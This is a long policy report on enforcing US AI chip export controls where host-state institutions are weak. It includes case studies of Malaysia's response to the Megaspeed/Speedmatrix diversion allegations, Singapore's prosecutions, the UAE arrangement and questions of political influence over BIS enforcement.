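# Enforcing AI chip export controls and compute-reporting rules where institutions are weak

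## What the rules require and what makes institutions weak

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending powerful processors to certain countries or customers. In this report, "AI chip" means a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under these laws, or a server containing such processors. The United States writes most of the rules that matter, because American companies design most of the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency responsible. BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and later extended the restrictions to dozens of other countries. In November 2026 it turned to companies that only rent the chips' computing power over a network.

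The exporting state writes the law, but much of the work of applying it falls to the host state, the country where a chip arrives, passes through or is installed. The host state supplies the customs officers, the company registry, the police and the courts. In some host states these institutions are weak, meaning that officials enforce formal rules poorly or selectively, or that governments change the rules so often that nobody plans around them. The outcome of a case there may depend on whether the importer knows the minister.

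### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American chip designers, send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which etches them onto silicon. A packaging company joins the silicon to stacks of fast memory, and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro mount the finished chips, often eight to a machine. The servers then enter ordinary commerce. A distributor buys in bulk, a reseller finds a customer, and a data-centre operator installs the servers and may rent them out by the hour. The biggest cloud companies buy directly.

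The inputs to a typical chip may cross 70 or more borders before the product reaches its final customer, according to an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Enforcement gets harder as a chip moves down the supply chain, from a few large companies with a great deal to lose to many small ones, some with little more than a name and a bank account. One company can also own a server that a second company runs for a third to use. Diversion, which means moving controlled chips to an unauthorised user, place or use, can happen at any of these handovers.

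### Why American law follows a chip abroad

The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, covers everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, generally 25 percent by value and 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. The foreign direct product rule covers chips that these provisions could miss, such as one that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Singapore. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For AI chips, the rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets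 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip also stays under control after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

Falling under the regulations is not the same as needing permission. It gives BIS jurisdiction, and other provisions then determine whether a transaction needs an export licence, which is BIS's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient for a stated use. BIS weighs applications under a published policy that may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. Three movements can require a licence:

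- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

American law may require a licence when a data centre in Malaysia sells its servers to another company in the country, even though the servers don't cross a border.

A customer's identity can matter as much as its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people that need a licence, usually refused, to receive controlled American goods. For years the restriction did not cover unlisted subsidiaries, however close their ties to a listed parent. The BIS *News and Updates* (2026) page records that the agency tried to end this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The trade calls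 this the Affiliates Rule.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the regulations use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. Manufacturers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so their advertised speed already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 times 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The main control on data-centre chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for a chip with high performance for its silicon area. The method for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the regulations, adds up the TPP of each chip,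 so a thousand H200s come to about 15.8 million.

BIS cannot force entry to a building in Kuala Lumpur, even where the rules give it jurisdiction. *Part 734* provides for end-use checks abroad, which are visits or enquiries to confirm that the declared user has the goods and is using them as declared. It also commits BIS officers to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host state's laws, and in practice they need someone local to let them in.

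### Shipments, remote use and reports

Rules on AI computing now regulate three different things, and each asks something different of the people who enforce it.

Shipping rules apply to a physical object, so an officer can check a crate against its papers and the consignee against the licence. Corruption here takes a familiar form and has familiar remedies.

Rules on remote access cover the use of chips in another country over a network, typically by renting computing power. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the controls generally stopped Chinese companies from receiving advanced chips, but until November 2026 those companies could still rent capacity in data centres outside China. Enforcing a rule on remote use requires finding out who is behind a customer account, which can't be done by inspecting shipments. Some related rules cover models instead of chips. In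 2025 BIS briefly controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

Compute reporting is a duty to tell an authority what AI chips one holds, who uses them or how much computation a training run took. Some partial requirements already exist. Certain American-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil avoid a licence requirement only if BIS receives monthly reports on the transactions. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The authority has to rely on the filer's honesty unless it can check the report against a second source, which might be an electricity meter.

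A rule on chip shipments can fail because a customs officer takes a bribe. A rule on remote use can fail even when every official is honest, because nobody in the ministry knows how to read a cloud provider's customer records. A reporting rule can fail because nobody reads the reports, even if they arrive on time.

### How the American rules have changed since 2022

According to CSIS, the controls of 7 October 2022 reversed nearly 30 years of American trade policy. They restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links while retaining most of the processing power. BIS later judged that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

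A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed that gap by dropping link speed as a test. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the requirement covered 43 countries. Most of the newly covered countries got a presumption of approval. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo did not, and the requirement applied to them wherever they operated.

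The next large step, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule sorted the world into three tiers for chip licensing and added the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it left the text in the regulations. Exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, confirming that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force.

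Meanwhile, US policy towards China had loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026, moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, only just qualifies. The rule sets many conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, a US laboratory must test samples before export, and the applicant must list remote users from eight countries, including China. The buyer must also run "know your customer" (KYC) checks on who its own clients are, who owns them and what they will do with the chips.

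The easing applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai therefore gets a case-by-case review, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a customs officer in Johor would find it hard to work out.

The current framework is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies, and adds licence requirements for several countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, about eighteen months after BIS announced its rescission.

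### Formal rules and the rules people follow

Political scientists use the concept of informal institutions to describe the gap between law and practice. *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2004) defines them as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, pass on and enforce outside official channels. A habit qualifies only if people who break it are penalised, for example by losing a job, a contract or an invitation. The paper sorts informal institutions into four types by whether the formal rule works and whether the informal rule pushes towards the same result. The examples below are illustrations rather than cases.

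An informal institution is complementary when the formal rule works and the informal one supports it. For example, sales staff at a server builder may share an understanding that nobody books a large order from a month-old company without calling a colleague first. No regulation requires the call, but it makes the customer check on file more than a formality.

In an accommodating institution, people follow the letter of an enforced rule but defeat its purpose. The slowed-down chips of 2022 and the rented data centres come close. Such practices become a full institution once a whole trade expects its members to go right up to the legal limit and treats a firm that holds back as foolish or a bad partner.

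Competing institutions appear where a formal rule is weak and an informal one conflicts with it. For example, a customs officer may leave one importer's crates unopened because the importer's brother-in-law is in the cabinet and the last officer to open one now works at a desert border post. The officer is following an informal rule instead of the customs code. An informal network of officials, politicians and business owners upholds that rule. Its members are tied by favours, kinship, party or shared profit, and they can influence how a law applies.

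In the substitutive case, the formal rule is just as weak, but an informal rule achieves what the formal one was meant to achieve. A country might have an export-control act but nobody to administer it. Its distributors could still agree to cut off any reseller that cannot account for its servers, because they might all lose their supply from Nvidia after one scandal.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training won't help with the officer who leaves crates unopened, because that officer already knows how to open them. A reformer who breaks up the distributors' arrangement as a cartel may destroy the country's only control.

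### Laws that governments leave unenforced

A law can also fail when no rival rule competes with it. In *Variation in Institutional Strength* (2009), Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo measure the strength of a formal institution by whether the authorities enforce it and whether it lasts. Scholars of rich democracies had tended to take both for granted. Where rules are unstable, people have little reason to invest in obeying them, because the rules may change under the next government or even next month.

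The United States enforces its chip export rules fairly well but changes them too often. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, the maximum the statute allows. But a data-centre owner abroad who set up a compliance system in 2023 has since had to keep up with two new frameworks, one that never applied and one that arrived in November 2026. The newest rule also reinterprets an old one. According to its preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an existing control "is not, and has never been limited" in the way some companies had read it, and BIS advises companies that broke that control to report themselves.

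When companies complained in 2022 about the lack of notice, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That is a fair reason to tighten a rule abruptly, but it does not explain why BIS left an abandoned rule in the regulatory code for a year and a half.

Governments sometimes choose not to enforce a law. In *Forbearance* (2016), Alisha Holland studied Latin American cities where politicians let street vendors and squatters break the law. She found that politicians often did so on purpose, because enforcement would have lost them votes among the poor. The usual explanation had been that the state lacked the means to enforce the law. Holland calls this forbearance, meaning non-enforcement that is intentional and that the politician can revoke. The power to revoke matters for chips too, because a reseller who can operate only while a minister allows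 it has a strong reason to keep the minister happy. But Holland's vendors were poor, and tolerance served as a kind of welfare for them, a justification that doesn't apply to a dealer in H200 servers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell forbearance from incapacity, because the rules go unenforced either way. One way to distinguish them is to find out where a case stopped. If inspectors never found the missing servers, the state may lack skill or staff. If they reported finding the servers but heard nothing more from the prosecutor, hiring more inspectors will not help.

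*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) describes a further kind of failure. Governments under pressure from donors or partners often adopt the outward form of a successful institution without its function. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have evolved the colours of venomous ones. In the case of AI chips, a host state might have a modern export-control act, a control list copied from a richer country and a licensing office, but no record of refusing a licence. Such mimicry can be rational. If Washington rewards a country for passing a law and cannot easily see whether anyone applies it, passing the law without applying it is the easier way to earn the reward.

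CSIS found that American allies generally lack equivalents of the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule, but that most could restrict advanced chips under existing laws. Missing powers therefore do not fully explain why their controls differ from Washington's. The other factors are capacity, meaning whether an agency is able to enforce a rule, and will, meaning whether those who control the agency want it enforced. Both vary from rule to rule within one country, so states cannot simply be sorted into strong and weak. Erin McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) documents offices in Ghana and elsewhere that worked well inside administrations that mostly did not. A government that cannot search every parcel at its airport may still be able to inspect its only two large data centres, if somebody powerful wants them inspected.

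The United States, the richest state in the system, also enforces selectively. Less than two months after publishing the Affiliates Rule, BIS suspended it in response to trade negotiations with China and moved its effective date to 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension was public and lawful, unlike a minister's private instruction to customs. It was not due to a lack of capacity, since BIS received an extra $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while the rule was suspended, to enforce export controls and protect sensitive technology.

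## Finding out who decides whether a rule is enforced

Officials have usually made at least four decisions before a chip smuggler pays a fine. Someone notices that servers are missing or that a declaration looks wrong (detection), and someone passes the matter to an agency with the power to act (referral). That agency gathers evidence (investigation), and a prosecutor, court or minister imposes a penalty (sanction). Any of these people can end the case, often without leaving a trace, so outsiders may never learn that there was one.

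For each enforcement decision, an analyst can write down which office has the legal power to make it, usually named in the statute, and who can stop that office from using its power. The second might be the person who can transfer the inspector, or the one whose approval the prosecutor waits for. The two are often the same. Where they differ, money is a common reason, so the analyst also lists everyone who benefits from the chips: the importer, the landlord that houses the servers, the bank that lent against them and the ministry that counts them as foreign investment.

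The analyst can then ask why a step failed, taking the possible causes in this order:

- Missing law: if every alleged fact were proved, would anyone have committed an offence?
- Missing capacity: does the agency have the staff, skills and information to act? The best test is to supply whatever it lacks and see whether it uses it.
- Missing will: given the same law and the same information, does the agency treat a well-connected suspect as it treats an unknown one?

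Will comes last because it is the easiest of the three to allege and the hardest to prove.

### What one blocked step does to the total

Suppose that each of the four steps succeeds in 80 percent of cases. The share of violations that end in a penalty is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.41$$

so officials who are fairly good at everything still miss more than half. Now suppose that a patron gets control of one step, perhaps the decision to prosecute, and cuts its success rate to 10 percent:

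$$0.8^3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.05$$

A foreign donor who doesn't know about the patron might pay for scanners, training and a new investigations unit. If that raises the other three steps to 95 percent, the total is

$$0.95^3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.09$$

The donor would have done slightly better by raising only the blocked step, from 10 to 20 percent, which gives about 10 percent.

The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, so that passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing the next. In practice, failures cluster. Suppose 80 percent of a country's cases pass each step, but the same 20 percent, all involving well-connected violators, fail every time. Four violations in five then end in a penalty, about twice the rate the multiplication gives, but the well-connected violators are never penalized. The national penalty rate would look excellent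 even if those violators imported most of the chips.

The model also assumes that each case has only one route. If a second agency could bring the blocked case on its own and succeeded half the time, the chance of getting past the patron would rise from 10 to 55 percent, and the total from 5 to 28 percent. The model leaves out learning as well. Inspectors who see prosecutors drop their cases eventually stop sending them, so a block at the end of the chain lowers the success rate at the beginning.

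### Malaysia's response to Speedmatrix

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware and that the United States put on its Entity List in November 2026. One suspicion is that chips it brought into Malaysia went on to China. Another is that they stayed where they were and worked for Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Malaysian government's public position moved a good deal in three weeks:

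- 10 November: Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said that his ministry had opened no investigation because it had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. It would assess credible evidence or a formal foreign request, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*.
- 12 November: Johari said that he had no plans to investigate, and that he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use. According to Malaysiakini's *Miti*, he also told reporters that day that Malaysia would look into whether the company had broken export restrictions.
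- 13 November: The ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, as CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that there was no sign of re-export and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.
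- 14 November: Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, the home minister, disclosed that police had been investigating chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025. He did not say whether the investigation covered Speedmatrix.
- 18 November: Johari said that he had yet to see documents showing that data-centre tenants had traded or re-exported the chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.
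- 24 November: A day after the American blacklisting, Malaysia prepared to advise its data centres not to host or serve the listed companies.
- 1 December: Johari asked Washington for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

On paper, Malaysia's trade ministry is in charge. It leads a committee under the Strategic Trade Act, and the investigation into alleged Nvidia chip diversion also involves the police, customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*. Malaysiakini's *Dakwaan M'sia pintas sekatan cip Nvidia ke China* adds that the police received the American allegations through the ministry and report their progress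 back to it.

That office is also responsible for attracting investment. Data centres made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Industry estimates cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers told the newspaper about half of the financing deals for new projects stalled after the scandal broke.

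The conglomerate YTL is one landlord with a lot at stake. Its power company, YTL Power, lost an eighth of its market value within days of a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. YTL Power called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. All this shows who would lose from an aggressive investigation, but there is no public evidence that any of them tried to prevent one.

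Malaysian law had gaps. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and it did not require data centres to disclose their end users. It has required a permit to re-export the chips since July 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the report in The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) that the government admits it has no specific law against re-export. Timing could also be a problem for a prosecutor. The New York Times used trade records to trace more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, which arrived between June 2024 and June 2025, before the permit rule existed. If any of those chips left Malaysia before July 2025, a false customs declaration might be easier to charge.

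Capacity was also lacking, though less clearly in this case than in general. Johari had no customer data from the data centres, and a landlord that supplies only space and power may not know who uses the servers. But his ministry knew that Speedmatrix was importing chips, and it had made verification visits to data centres where the company was a tenant. In December 2025, Megaspeed claimed that inspections by the ministry and others had found nothing illegal. Eleven months later, the ministry replied that it had never cleared anyone. A newspaper had found the shipments in trade records. Export records may be less useful, since a smuggler is unlikely to file an honest manifest.

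The evidence doesn't settle whether the ministry was willing to enforce the rules. On the innocent reading, Johari meant that nothing met a legal threshold when he said he had no evidence. An allegation passed on by American officials isn't a formal request, and a general police inquiry into diversion isn't an investigation of one company. He may also have known little about the inquiry, because it began under a different trade minister. On the suspicious reading, the ministry preferred not to look, used the absence of a formal request as an excuse, and acted once the scandal had made inaction more damaging. The order of events fits this reading, since the customs check followed Huang's resignation and the advice to data centres followed the blacklisting. *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue* reports that Malaysia was also negotiating over American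 tariffs when the Cabinet heard the instruction to avoid the listed companies. But an honest ministry would also have reacted to new information.

Malaysian customs has acted against other suspects. In October 2026 it seized 30 servers declared as electronic components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and it linked five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit to one syndicate, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. This suggests that there is no general lack of will to enforce the rules, but it doesn't settle the question about Speedmatrix, because a mislabelled shipment at an airport is a much easier case than a large tenant whose servers may never have left the building.

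A government can also be unwilling to enforce a rule because it openly declines to take America's side in a trade dispute, without anyone having paid a bribe. HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers* reports that Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions preventing Chinese companies from investing and producing chips there.

The gaps in law and information are well documented, but the evidence that officials lack the will to enforce the rules is mainly a matter of timing. Johari's request for a buyer list offers a fair test. If Washington supplies the names and the ministry still doesn't check whether the servers are there, lack of information will no longer be a convincing explanation for its inaction.

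### Singapore's different starting point

Like Malaysia, Singapore takes the legal position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry promised independent checks under its own law and "based on the evidence available", a phrase that Singapore's home affairs ministry had used the day before.

But Singapore had started 21 months earlier, without waiting for a foreign request. An anonymous tip about servers moving through the city to Malaysia led to raids in February 2025 and fraud charges against three men, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police did not need an American law or a Malaysian permit rule, because a company that lies in Singapore about where its servers are going can be committing fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.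 Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that by November 2026 the authorities had charged five people and six companies in a related case, including an executive facing 41 charges over 917 servers.

Singapore also had less to lose from a crackdown on transit trade, which would leave most of its data centres unaffected. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Nvidia attributes 22 percent of its revenue to sales in Singapore, but only about 1 percent of the chips are used there.

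Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed itself has produced little so far. Police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over declarations about server purchases. They returned her passport, and the authorities barred her from re-entering Singapore because she had understated her role in the company. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

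Part of the trouble was that Singapore's investigators could not get evidence from the United States, the country that wanted the chips controlled. The police sought records from Supermicro, which gave "limited cooperation". From September 2025 they repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help but got little. When reporters asked about this, the FBI did not reply and the Justice Department referred them to an earlier press statement, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. That statement announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder over servers allegedly sent to China through a South-east Asian front company, so American prosecutors may have been protecting a case of their own.

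### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati government would struggle to claim that it lacks the capacity to enforce rules. It is rich, a few organisations run the big data centres, and Abu Dhabi's ruling family has authority over both the state and much of the AI industry. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is national security adviser and also chairs G42, the country's leading AI company.

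In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI. Acting on it, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 10 July 2026 that the Emirati government and "certain companies" could receive AI chips and servers without individual licences. The Bureau did not name the companies. It justified the wider easing of controls on the UAE by citing the two countries' military partnership, and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. It did not cite any Emirati record of stopping chip diversion. American officials normally learn who is buying from a licence application, before anything ships. Without an application, enforcement depends more on whatever conditions and checks apply afterwards.

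It makes little sense to multiply the probabilities of the four steps as if they were independent when one family can start or stop all of them. Enforcement may be close to certain or close to impossible, depending on what the family wants. This could suit the US government quite well, because rulers whose economic plans depend on American chips have a strong reason to forbid diversion, and nobody in the country is likely to defy them. The arrangement offers much less protection if the offender is a company that the family owns.

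Decisions on the American side may be personal as well. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, had put $2 billion into a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, to pay for another investment. That deal became public about two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy. Trump said his sons handled the business and he had not known about the stake, and the White House has denied any conflict of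 interest.

Nobody has shown that the money bought the policy. But a ministry in Kuala Lumpur would attract suspicion if some of the people making its decisions also profited from them, and the same standard should apply here.

### Political influence inside the exporting state

Formally, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes American chip rules, and a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* explains. In practice, others can take over these decisions. When the Bureau released the November 2026 rule on remote access, its press release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China came five weeks after an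 announcement in which Trump said the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds. That puts the American government among those who profit from the chips.

Trade bargaining has also affected enforcement. The Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule during talks with China and added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. It had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but did not list the company until ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that it had not done so. Officials may have held back to protect a criminal investigation, but the department had the legal power and the staff to act sooner.

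A congressional inquiry is now examining Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*. In August Nvidia approached the investigators directly and asked to meet one of them. A Commerce official told Reuters that the company said it had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. Nvidia's general counsel also reportedly called Kessler to ask why Singapore had detained Alice Huang, according to NDTV Profit's *House Democrats Seek Records On Nvidia Sway Over Megaspeed Probe*.

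On 19 November 2026 two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked the department for its communications with Nvidia. They also want to know why it paused its own investigation and left the Justice Department to lead. A separate inquiry concerns Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment firm that held about $310 million in Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to head the firm, and his sons now run it. The bureau's spokesperson said it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. As of late November, none of the inquiries had established improper influence.

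Some of this is ordinary, since a supplier is an important witness who has to talk to investigators, and the Justice Department normally leads criminal cases. It is less ordinary for a company to approach the people examining its sales and tell them that their boss approves. The government also stayed close to Nvidia afterwards. On the day of the Megaspeed listing, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang after Trump had publicly called for his return, and the company said that its board had received input from senior government officials, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

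In the United States, Congress offers a second route for a stalled case. Meeks is likely to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January 2027, when his party takes control of Congress. That would let him issue subpoenas instead of only sending letters as a minority member.

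## Choosing who enforces and who pays the inspector

One way round a blocked office is to give its job to someone else. For AI chips there are five realistic candidates.

| Enforcer | What it can see | Whom it answers to | How an informal network could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state agency | Customs, tax, company and police records | Its minister | Transfers, promotions, budgets |
| Exporting state's officers abroad | Licence files, export filings, intelligence | Their own government | A tip-off before the visit, refused access, lobbying in the home capital |
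| Chip supplier | Orders, serial numbers, repair requests | Shareholders and the exporting state | The promise of a large order, its own sales staff |
| Data-centre operator | Racks, power use, tenants or customer accounts | Owners and lenders | The tenant's rent, or an owner who belongs to the network |
| Accredited private auditor | Whatever its contract opens | Whoever hires it and whoever accredits it | The next contract, or a bribe to the person who visits |

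Only the host-state agency can enter a locked building without the owner's consent, seize servers or make a bank hand over its records. These powers make it the best enforcer where officials want the rule enforced, but the most valuable target for capture where they don't. The other four can produce evidence, but they must then either get someone with police powers to act on it or settle for cutting off future supply.

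A businessman in Johor would find it hard to get an American officer transferred, but the officer has to arrange access in advance. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how an end-use check works. A specialist picks a risky shipment and notifies the host government, the company or both. An officer then arranges a date, makes the visit and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or, if the check could not be completed, unverified. A company with a friend in the ministry could learn the date without bribing the officer.

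Advance notice of an inspection gives a violator time to prepare. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro staged an inspection using non-working replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

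The supplier knows what it built, and it can act without a court, as Nvidia did when it blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months before the US government did. But the law gives suppliers a reason to stay ignorant. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a reseller sells chips on only if they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. BIS says that warning signs create a duty to ask and that a company may not deliberately avoid finding out, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025) reports that a Senate inquiry found some large chipmakers did not routinely audit their distributors. A supplier's compliance staff may also work for a suspect, since one of the men charged in the Supermicro case was a co-founder and board member.

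Of the possible enforcers, only the data-centre operator is on the premises every day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns them. But if an operator has one large tenant, an honest report could drive that tenant out and leave the building empty.

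Accredited auditors for chips do not exist yet. How much they or any other enforcer would add depends on who has power over them. If a local audit firm and the customs service both need the goodwill of the same family, the firm does not give the country a second independent enforcer.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The number had barely changed by the summer of 2025, when Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put it at 12 and Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) put it at 11. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

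The number of overseas enforcement posts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since grown. In July 2026 the bureau's head told a House committee that the fiscal year 2027 budget request would raise it from 25 to 65. The testimony (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) does not specify whether all 25 posts were filled. The request would also increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. In total, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

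Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security already handle an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. Figures for fiscal year 2025 support his argument. David Peters (2026), who runs the bureau's enforcement arm, told Congress that the arm cost $87 million that year and brought in $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

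But half of those penalties came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, which paid $95 million. An agency that justifies its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue rich American companies before the foreign shell companies that receive many smuggled chips, because the shell companies don't pay.

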